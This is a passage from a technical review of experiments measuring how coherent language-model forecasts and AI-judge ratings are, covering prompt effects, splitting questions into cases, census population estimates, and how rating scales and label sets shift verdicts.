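The coherence scores differed by a factor of nearly 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Next-day stock returns are hard to predict, which probably leaves little room for one model to be much more accurate than another. The models still ranked similarly on the two scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns during training, which could affect their accuracy but should not make them less coherent, since a model that had memorized every outcome could answer 0 or 1 each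 time without contradiction.

Language models answered less coherently when questions linked several outcomes. Adding events to a set can never lower the score, because the bettor gains more tickets to trade, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, with eight events each. In some sets, the joint events divided up all of one bin, such as "stock A falls sharply" combined with each possible result for stock B. In others, the joint events belonged to different bins. Sets with a complete division scored about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days. Some increase is unsurprising, since a complete division adds an equation that imprecise answers can violate.

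### The same events in a different prompt

The researchers then kept the 14 events fixed and changed the prompt given to GPT-OSS-120B. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each bin made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to calculate those frequencies itself and then apply judgment made them much less coherent. Adding the company's name slightly increased incoherence, and a news headline increased it further.

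Irrelevant remarks could raise incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the user guessed that "the probability is around 70%" and one expressing optimism. Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning had a detectable effect. The 70 percent guess probably has such a large effect because the same note accompanies every question. If it pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 0.70, their sum rises above one. This resembles the lean towards one half, except that the user supplies the number.

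When a single prompt covered all 14 events, incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing events without a close logical connection increased it. The full-list result shows that the model can make one set of answers consistent, but those answers might still change if someone divided the returns into eight bins instead of four.

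Averaging five runs helped only a little. The score of an average can't exceed the average of the individual scores, and it is lower when errors in different runs cancel out. But 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs, so few errors could cancel. A panel of repeated runs of one model would have the same problem.

All these results come from one type of question, and about 95 percent of the answers came from one model. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of the tests partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. A less coherent model might respond quite differently to irrelevant remarks, full lists or averaging.

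### Separate sessions and shared ones

Asking related questions together brings a similar gain on other forecasting questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a language model's forecasts as usually incoherent when a system queries the model separately for each event. For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five.

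Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. They looked for probabilities that added up to the wrong total, larger events that got lower probabilities than smaller ones, and descriptions of the same event that got different probabilities. In separate chats, the models usually made each kind of error in more than half of the cases. Within a single chat, errors fell to 10 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4.

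The problem can be worse when a system sends different outcomes to different models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each judged whether one sector would produce the largest IPO of an American AI startup in 2026. None of them saw the other three sectors, and their probabilities added up to 2.50. Across 100 such lists of outcomes, showing each model the other outcomes reduced the average distance from coherence from 0.235 to 0.090. (This distance is the square root of the summed squared corrections, so it isn't comparable with the stock-return scores.) Each model still judged the same outcome, so seeing the alternatives must have changed the answers. The averages don't show how much any one probability changed.

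In another of Kotawala's tests, the distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but the prompts also disclosed the other models' probabilities, so copying could explain part of the improvement. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was still incoherent on nearly every list, though less so.

Putting the questions in one request doesn't help every system. TypeSafe's Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Li, He and Li (2026) found in *Beyond Calibration* that its answers were equally incoherent whether they sent ten related questions together or one at a time.

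### Errors in opposite directions

Li and colleagues also provide good evidence against assuming that language models share the human pattern. They took 160 short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "Y or Z", the other two labels. Since exactly one label applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for the other two questions. The table compares these values with the average answers from Jev and from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The last column shows the simple model's predictions for yes-or-no questions if $\lambda$ is 0.28, the value that fits Jev's answers for single labels.

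| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Simple model, λ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "The label is Y or Z" | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Jev's three single-label probabilities sum to 1.14 on average, which is consistent with a lean towards one half. Its answers to "Y or Z" also fit this lean, but its answers to "not X" do not. Qwen's single-label probabilities sum to only 0.71. A lean towards one half would have pushed the sum above 1, so Qwen seems to lean towards "no" instead.

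People tend to judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts. Both models did the reverse, giving "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", although the two statements mean the same thing here.

Qwen's figures also depend on how the researchers obtain them. Those in the table come from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, its single-label answers averaged 0.34, very close to coherent, and its answers to "not X" were slightly too high. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap. Models that did well on multiple-choice questions about probability often assigned the wrong probabilities to the possible next words when completing a story about the same situation.

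Opposite errors are less of a problem for a panel than shared ones. An equally weighted linear pool of Jev and Qwen would bring the total for the three labels to about 0.93, closer to 1 than either model's own total. But a developer can't rely on this without first measuring whether each judge's total tends to be above or below 1.

### Changing only the list of options

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev directly for the human pattern by keeping an event fixed and changing only the alternatives listed beside it. They registered their plan in advance and made almost 300,000 calls. Most of the tasks involved reading a short message from a customer and identifying what the customer wanted. For each message, they offered the correct label and its strongest rival, then added other options.

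They measured the log-odds of the correct label against its rival, which an irrelevant option should not change. In messages where both labels were plausible, adding a plainly off-topic option typically shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to 0.55 and somewhat more than the variation between identical calls. The shift grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them off-topic, it was typically about 1.0, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 or 0.27. On average, the long lists lowered the odds of the correct label.

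Jev's answers therefore depend on the list, but they shift only slightly towards equal shares. Under the simple model, every option on a list of $n$ gets at least $\lambda/n$. A single off-topic option got at most 0.001 on a list of three, so $\lambda$ is at most about 0.003. In the test with 253 added options, those options together got only 6.8 percent, which limits $\lambda$ to about 0.07. The experiments with people implied values of 0.15 or more.

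Rajput and colleagues also listed the rival label twice, in different words, which is similar to splitting an outcome. The correct label's average probability barely changed, from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have fallen to about 0.49 if Jev had kept the original rival label's weight the same and given the paraphrase equal weight. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made Jev's answers independent of the list, but its top choice was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

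This stability may not extend to other systems. A small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt was much more sensitive than Jev, with typical shifts of 0.7 to 1.1 from one added option. A model that scored each option separately hardly changed.

Merging options has a larger effect in decision models that answer questions about images. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested a family of these models, called d3, on 1,050 multiple-choice questions. They joined options with the word "or" and compared the merged option's probability with the sum of its parts' probabilities. In the smallest model, the merged option's probability was on average 11.5 percentage points below that sum. In 31 percent of cases, it was at least 5 points below the probability of the more likely part alone. In the largest model, merged options were 5.4 points below the sum.

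In one example, the researchers asked the model where a guitar stood in relation to a dog. The model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98 when it was one of three options. When the researchers merged it with "bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31, and the model chose "center". A lean towards equal shares can't explain this, because with two options it would pull the merged option's probability from at least 0.98 towards 0.50, but never below 0.50.

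The number of options also seems to matter less here than merging them. In the smallest model, adding an option from an unrelated question changed the relative probabilities of the original options by about 5.5 points, roughly as much as reordering the same options. Merging and splitting options changed the answers by 14.8 points. The models may handle options containing "or" badly. Jev's answers also suggest this, since they were lower for "Y or Z" than for "not X". If so, "faulty" would be a safer label for a grading panel than "minor fault or serious fault".

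No comparable experiment has been done on forecasts and grades from current general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Researchers would ask each model for the probability of one event, such as the warmest March on record, describing it in identical words each time but dividing the other possibilities into one, three or nine options. They would also repeat and reword each question to measure how much the answers vary when the options stay the same. They could then estimate $\lambda$ for each model from any fall in the event's probability as the number of options grew.

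## Experiments with language models: splitting a question into cases and recombining

A developer can also split a question by circumstances. Whether an answer is acceptable may depend, for example, on whether the source it cites supports it. A judge can give the probability that the source does, then the probability of "acceptable" in each case, and the developer can combine these figures. The law of total probability determines what the result must be. If exactly one of the cases $z$ is true, then

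$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z),$$

where $P(X\mid z)$ is the probability of $X$ if case $z$ is true. Each product $P(z)P(X\mid z)$ is the probability of "X and z", so this is again a test of whether the parts of an event add up to the whole, like the betting tests, except that each part now takes two answers.

Suppose judge F gives a probability of 0.70 that the source supports an answer. F also gives a probability that the answer is acceptable, which is 0.70 if the source supports it and 0.20 if it doesn't. The recombined probability that the answer is acceptable is 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.55. If F gives 0.64 when asked directly whether the answer is acceptable, the result depends on whether the developer split the question. Splitting it by something else, such as whether the arithmetic is right, might give a third figure, whereas a coherent judge would give the same figure every time.

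### Rebuilding a population from its subgroups

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied the law to populations. They split a population into two groups, split each group in two again, and so on, so three rounds gave eight groups. They described each group to a model in words and asked for an estimate. They then averaged the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population, to get a figure for the whole. With a coherent model, this figure would be the same after any number of splits, but frontier models widely failed this test across several kinds of problem.

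In persona prompting, a model answers as a member of a described group. Population estimates combined from the model's estimates for smaller groups often matched human data better than its direct estimate for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the macro fallacy. It held across tasks and different ways of dividing the population, and a different style of prompt recovered part of the gain. They conclude that models contain relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it in their overall estimates.

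An earlier study by Li, Li and Qiu (2025), *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggests one possible cause. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions, on abortion and unauthorized immigration, from a large survey of American voters. The models' accuracy varied with how finely the researchers divided the population, and their answers underrepresented minority opinions within each group. They suggest that training rewards a model for matching the person it is answering. If 60 percent of a group holds some view, giving that view every time matches 60 percent of people, while giving it 60 percent of the time matches only 52 percent.

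A model that always gives the majority view would estimate overall support more accurately with finer groups, but only if the groups separate people who disagree. Suppose 80 percent of one half of a population supports a policy and 30 percent of the other half does, so that overall support is 55 percent. The model would report 100 percent support for the whole population. For the two halves it would report 100 and 0 percent, which average 50. If support were 55 percent in both halves, the average would still be 100.

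Recombining might also help because it averages more answers. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) tested this with population counts. The US Census divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups, so the block groups' populations must add up to the tract's. The researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for the populations of 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of their block groups, with a separate request for each area. For the two models, the sum of the block-group estimates typically differed from the tract estimate by 12.0 and 12.6 percent. Variation between identical requests would produce a gap of only about 5 or 6 percent.

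A larger test with 300 tracts and three GPT models compared the estimates with exact census counts. On the half of the tracts set aside for comparing methods, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate of a tract's population was typically wrong by a factor of 1.20. Averaging twelve direct estimates barely changed this error, but adding up the block-group estimates reduced it to 1.14 and took fewer calls than the averaging. The sum was also more accurate than the direct answer for the other two models, and for counts of housing units. Extra averaging therefore can't explain the whole gain, at least for census areas.

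However, the sums had their own error, which depended on the number of parts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the sum was typically slightly below the tract estimate when a tract had two block groups, and 37 percent above it when the tract had six or seven. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the model's estimates being pulled towards a typical size. Suppose a model moves each estimate halfway towards 1,200 people, and a tract of 4,000 people is divided into equal block groups. With two block groups, the model answers 1,600 for each, a total of 3,200. With five, it answers 1,000 for each, a total of 5,000. The lean towards one half on yes-or-no questions inflates totals in the same way.

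Sixty of the tracts contained only one block group, so the tract and the block group were the same place. The prompts gave the same location and land area, and differed only in the type of area, its code and its description. The models still gave estimates 17 to 29 percent lower for the block group than for the tract.

### Separating inconsistency from wording

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the law on questions where the model has to work out the cases from evidence in the prompt. Scientist AI, a prediction system proposed by the organization LawZero, can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations. This led Potash to ask whether existing models already give the same answer both ways.

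In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the share of sources that are careful, how often careful and careless sources are right, and each source's track record. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. One source, a gazette, reports that it won't. The gazette is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These figures recombine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of them in a separate session.

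A second family of items concerns machine faults and an inspection log. In the third, models use tables of counts to work out what would happen under a different treatment. The fourth uses claims with several parts, such as "company X publishes author Y and has its headquarters in building Z", with invented names so that models can't answer from memory. Some versions state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually". Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so each has an exact answer.

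Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The measure is the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and its recombined answer:

$$r=\log\frac{P_{\text{direct}}}{1-P_{\text{direct}}}-\log\frac{P_{\text{recombined}}}{1-P_{\text{recombined}}}.$$

Near even odds, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The wording of an item could cause a gap, so Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one item are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, they average zero, so the gap varies with the wording but the model's direct answer is not consistently higher or lower than its recombined one. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the gap varies less, but the direct answer is higher than the recombined one in every wording.

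To measure the lasting part across $n$ comparisons, let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap for comparison $i$ over the three wordings, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance between wordings. Then

$$(\text{persistent gap})^2=\frac1n\sum_i\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy gaps leaves a third of the noise variance. With that variance removed, an unstable but coherent model would score about zero.

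In the table, a positive lean means the direct answers tend to be higher than the recombined ones. The last column gives the share of all comparisons in which the recombined answer was closer to the truth.

| Model | Mean gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap | Lean | Correlation of gap with error | Recombined closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 47% |
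| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.50 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 0.49 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 0.40 | 44% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of less than two percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap, but GLM's came mostly from wording, so averaging its answers over several wordings should remove much of it. Most of Gemini's would persist. Because the persistent gap is estimated from only 83 comparisons, it is clearly above zero for only four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku). The persistent gap can exceed the mean gap, as it does for DeepSeek, because squaring gives a few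 large gaps more influence.

The averages also mix easy and hard items. When the prompt for a source or fault item stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. For claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, the average gap ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.69. Grading is probably more like the items with verbal evidence, since judges rarely get exact probabilities.

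Potash compared wordings of the same item and found no model whose gap reliably shrank or grew with the amount of reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

### Opposite leans, and gaps as a warning

Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its recombined ones and Gemini's tended to be lower, most clearly for the claims with several parts. Such a claim is true only if every part is, so Haiku's pattern resembles people's tendency to overestimate the probability that several things are all true. These opposite tendencies might partly cancel in a panel. But most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from one model's answers would remove little of it.

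In every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). The direct answer's error was about two to five times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A developer could therefore use large gaps to pick out cases for human review without knowing the right answers.

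A small gap is weaker evidence, because both answers can be wrong in the same direction. For one Chicago tract in Shah and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol's two totals differed by only 4.2 percent, but both were about 40 percent below the census figure.

The gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the recombined answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini and 28 percent of the time for Haiku. The errors in DeepSeek's recombined answers came mainly from poor estimates of how likely each case was, and less from its estimates of what would follow in each case.

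An item about batteries shows how a direct answer can go wrong. Under fast charging, batteries from a newer production line kept their capacity more often than batteries from an older one, and technicians had fast-charged mostly batteries from the newer line. The question was how likely a battery from either line would be to keep its capacity under fast charging. GLM answered 0.375, the success rate among the batteries that technicians actually fast-charged, which gives the newer line too much weight. GLM's separate answers about the two lines and their shares were all correct, and combining them gave the right answer, 0.275.

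### When splitting helps

Splitting often improved the estimates for populations and census tracts, but in Potash's test every model's direct answer was closer to the truth more often than not. A study of text classification, *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026), found even larger differences between systems. Joy gave 2,500 short texts to Jev, the decision model from the earlier experiments, and to Laya, a model with about 421 million parameters. In one of the three datasets, CLINC150, each text is a user's request with one of 150 specific labels, which are grouped into ten broad categories.

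Joy asked each system to choose among all the specific labels, then among the broad categories. Each system also chose a specific label within every category, assuming the text belonged there. A label's recombined probability is the probability of its category multiplied by the label's probability within that category. On CLINC150, choosing labels by recombined probability lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Recombining also hurt Jev and helped Laya on the other two datasets.

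Recombining can produce worse probabilities even when it produces better labels. On one of the other datasets, it raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but the average gap between Laya's confidence and accuracy grew from 0.046 to 0.124. A panel that averages probabilities could lose more from the worse probabilities than it gains from the better labels.

Laya's software also makes its probabilities depend on the number of options. Before converting the model's raw scores to probabilities, it divides them by a number that is smaller for longer lists. If the undivided scores would make one option four times as probable as another, Laya makes it about twice as probable on a list of two, and sixteen times as probable on a list of eleven or more. Laya would therefore show framing dependence even if its raw scores never changed. Joy notes that these settings can contribute to differences between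 lists of different lengths.

Splitting may help in some studies and not in others because the tasks differ. A model estimating the opinions of a whole country, or the population of a tract, starts with little information, and a description of each part gives it more specific information. In Potash's and Joy's tests, the prompt already contains the evidence, so splitting adds no information about the case but requires more answers, each of which can be wrong. Adding up block-group populations also requires no weights, whereas Potash's models had to estimate how likely each case was. None of these studies varied these differences one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, splitting is also riskier for grading, because the judge already has the text.

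### A panel on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer releases an output if the panel's average probability of "acceptable" is at least 0.60. Judge F from the start of this section and a second judge, G, have equal weights.

| | Source supports the answer | Acceptable if it does | Acceptable if it doesn't | Recombined | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge F | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
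| Judge G | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Average | | | | 0.545 | 0.635 |

The developer would release the output based on the direct answers but hold it back based on the recombined ones. Each judge's direct and recombined answers differ by about 0.37 log-odds, the same as Haiku's average gap. If the gap were 0.08, GPT-6.1 Sol's average, recombined answers of 0.545 would correspond to direct answers of about 0.565, and the output would stay below the threshold either way. A gap of 0.08 changes a decision only when the panel is already close to the threshold.

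Even when every judge is coherent, a panel's combined probability can also depend on whether the developer averages the judges' probabilities before or after recombining the cases. Suppose judge H gives 0.90 to "the source supports the answer", and gives "acceptable" 0.80 if it does and 0.20 if it doesn't. Judge K gives 0.10 to "the source supports the answer", and gives "acceptable" 0.40 in both cases. Their overall probabilities of "acceptable" are 0.74 and 0.40, which average 0.57. Averaging before recombining gives 0.50 for "the source supports the answer", and 0.60 and 0.30 for "acceptable" in the two cases, which recombine to 0.45.

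The second calculation does not keep each judge's answers together. H gives most of its probability to the case in which it rates the output as probably acceptable, but in the averages that case is no more likely than the other. Linear pooling preserves sums of probabilities but not the probabilities within each case. A developer who splits a question should therefore recombine each judge's answers before averaging across judges.

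## Experiments that change the rating scale or the labels given to AI judges

Most of the experiments so far asked models for probabilities, but AI judges usually give a score or choose a label. A rating scale is also a partition, because it divides quality, which varies by degrees, into a limited number of scores, and each output gets exactly one of them.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a model of this from educational testing. If an output has quality $\theta$, the probability that a judge gives it a score of $k$ or higher is

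$$P(Y\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}.$$

The cut-off $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to give a score of at least $k$ or a score below $k$, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of a cut-off. Merging two neighboring scores after the judge has answered removes one cut-off and leaves the others in place. If the prompt gives the judge a new scale instead, the judge has to score the outputs again, and the new cut-offs need not match the old ones.

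If AI judges estimated quality exactly and then converted the estimate to the scale they were given, a new scale would only change the units. A judge that gives an output 3 out of 5 would give it 6 out of 10. If the judge gives it 5 out of 10 instead, the output passes a 60 percent threshold on the first scale but fails it on the second.

Some difference is unavoidable because the eleven scores from 0 to 10 do not subdivide the six scores from 0 to 5. If each scale divides quality into equal intervals, "3 or more" out of 5 covers the top 50 percent of the range, while "6 or more" out of 10 covers the top 45 percent. These are slightly different events, so a shift between the two scales is not always framing dependence in the strict sense.

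### Separating the scale from the wording

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a scale by giving the same judges the same items and instructions and changing only the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) did this by having five models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. Their 16 scales differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. They converted each score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into $(r-a)/(b-a)$, then compared the 40 pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features.

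Changing one feature moved the converted score by about 0.10 on average, or a tenth of the scale. About 20 percent of texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds. Giving the models a detailed rubric did not make their scores more stable.

Rounding explains part of this. Suppose a judge's opinions never change and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a three-point scale of whole numbers, the judge has to round each opinion to the equivalent of 0, 0.5 or 1. This moves the score by 0.125 on average and puts 17 percent of texts in a different third of the range. But rounding can't explain why ratings differ between two scales with the same number of points that differ only in whether they include negative numbers. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive overall, and particularly sensitive to the inclusion of negative numbers.

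Measuring the effect of a new scale also requires a rewording baseline, which is how much the same judge's answers change when only the prompt's wording changes. If a new scale changes 20 percent of verdicts and a reworded prompt changes 8 percent, the scale accounts for about 12 points at most. Choi and colleagues create prompt variants by adding typos, inserting line breaks and substituting synonyms. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 15 groups of five prompts that share a scoring task but differ in details such as whether they address the model as a "judge" or an "expert evaluator".

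The baseline assumes that the reworded prompt has the same meaning as the original. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each item with two differently worded instructions, warns that this assumption can fail. A judge may not treat "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms, and a new phrase can shift its cut-offs even if the meaning is the same. The baseline is then too high, so the effect of the scale looks too small.

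In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models grade items in batches of 25. Placing items in a new random batch changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions about harmful comments and student answers, while renaming the item keys or rewording the instruction changed 4 to 8 percent. The experiment regrouped the items that shared a prompt, not the possible outcomes, so it indicates how large other presentation effects can be but is not a case of framing dependence.

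### Agreement with people on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rating scale affects how closely AI judges' scores match people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items from six benchmarks, using scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 for every item. Fractions were allowed on all three scales, so a judge could express the same opinion as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore changed the range of the scores more than how many different scores a judge could give.

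The main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares differences between items with disagreement between raters. For $n$ items and $k$ raters, the version for a single rater is

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{single}}=\frac{I-E}{I+(k-1)E+k(R-E)/n}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much the items' scores differ, $R$ how much the raters differ in overall harshness, and $E$ the remaining disagreement. To compare models with people, Li and colleagues treat the models' average as one rater and the people's average as another, so $k$ is 2. For the reliability of an average over all $k$ raters, they use

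$$\text{ICC}_{\text{average}}=\frac{I-E}{I+(R-E)/n}.$$

Suppose people give three items average scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the models give them 2, 3 and 4. The rankings match perfectly, but the models score each item one point higher. Then $I$ is 2, $R$ is 1.5 and $E$ is 0, so the single-rater ICC is 0.67. If people give 0, 2 and 4 and the models give 1, 3 and 5, the ICC rises to 0.89, because the one-point gap is smaller relative to the differences between items. The second measure, normalized mean absolute error, is the average gap divided by the length of the scale. On a 0–5 scale, it is 0.20 in both cases.

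Across all items, models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale (ICC 0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The scales rank in the same order by normalized error (0.111, 0.115 and 0.122). The ICCs for individual benchmarks varied much more.

| Benchmark | Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
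| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on four benchmarks but the lowest normalized error on only three. The 0–10 scale had the lowest ICC on five benchmarks and the highest on MT-Bench. This comparison used only 25 items from each benchmark, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

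The human raters also changed scales, so the weak result for 0–10 may come partly from them. The six men agreed less with each other on 0–10 than on 0–5 (ICCs of 0.836 and 0.904), while the six women agreed about equally well on both (0.932 and 0.933). From 0–5 to 0–10, the models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, compared with 0.026 for the women. The AI panel was most reliable on 0–10. The ranking of scales may therefore depend as much on how a few graduate students used them as on how the models did.

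Comparing each model's scores with its own scores on the other scales avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this with the benchmarks' full sets of items. Averaged over the six models, the ICC across the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.48 for the small Mistral model to 0.87 for Llama 3.3. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers partly random, so two runs on the same scale would probably have differed somewhat too.

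Temperature alone can affect agreement with people as much as the scale does. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini's ICC with the human average ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across four temperatures. This spread of 0.080 is larger than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales for the whole panel, although averages over six models should be steadier than one model's scores.

### Negative numbers and toxicity ratings

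*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) kept the human ratings fixed, so any change had to come from the models. The study used about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity, each with an average rating from 10 or 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated the sentences with three levels of prompt detail and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all the scores to the 1–7 range.

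On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was also 0.31, so almost every combination of model and prompt must have rated too high, and averaging such judges would not remove the bias. On the other three scales, the average size of the bias was between 0.10 and 0.13 points. In the most extreme case, changing the scale moved a model's average rating by 0.93 points, or 15.5 percent of the range.

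The 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales both offer seven whole numbers but give them different meanings, so finer or coarser grouping does not explain this shift. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treat zero as neutral, although on the −3 to 3 toxicity scale it means moderate toxicity and a harmless sentence should get −3. Sentiment does have a neutral middle, and the models rated it equally accurately on both scales. Jo and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people also reacted to negative numbers, choosing the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10.

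The next table compares the effect of changing the scale with the effects of changing the prompt's level of detail or the model. The figures are average changes in bias, in points on the 1–7 scale.

| What changes | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Excluding the negative scale, changing the scale had about half the effect of changing the prompt. The prompt comparison measures more than the effect of rewording, since the longer prompts added examples and guidance. The longer prompts also reduced the problem with negative numbers, presumably because they explained what each score meant.

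The two studies agree that judges are less stable on more subjective tasks, but they differ on which scale is best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the models' ratings were closer to people's on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales than on the seven-point scales, with average errors per sentence of 0.44 and 0.55 points. Li and colleagues found a small advantage for 0 to 5 over 0 to 100.

These findings are compatible because 0–100 is the only scale that the studies share. Rounding may also account for much of the difference. An average human rating can be 4.3, but a judge using whole numbers on a seven-point scale has to answer 4 or 5. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting fractions. Neither study therefore gives developers a good reason to prefer one scale for every task, but both give reasons to keep the scale fixed when comparing results.

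A finer scale can still help when the judge's scores serve as rewards for training another model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, keeping everything else the same. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings separated responses that would have received the same verdict, which gave the training process more to learn from. The benefit depended on the judge. Ratings gave better results in seven of the eight comparisons that used GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of the other eight.

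### A label for conflicting evidence

Changing the labels can alter verdicts more than changing the scale does, particularly if the original labels omit a possible outcome. A fact-checking judge might choose among "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". These labels do not cover every case, because evidence can also point both ways. For example, evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia might refute the claim for healthy people but mention a possible risk for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

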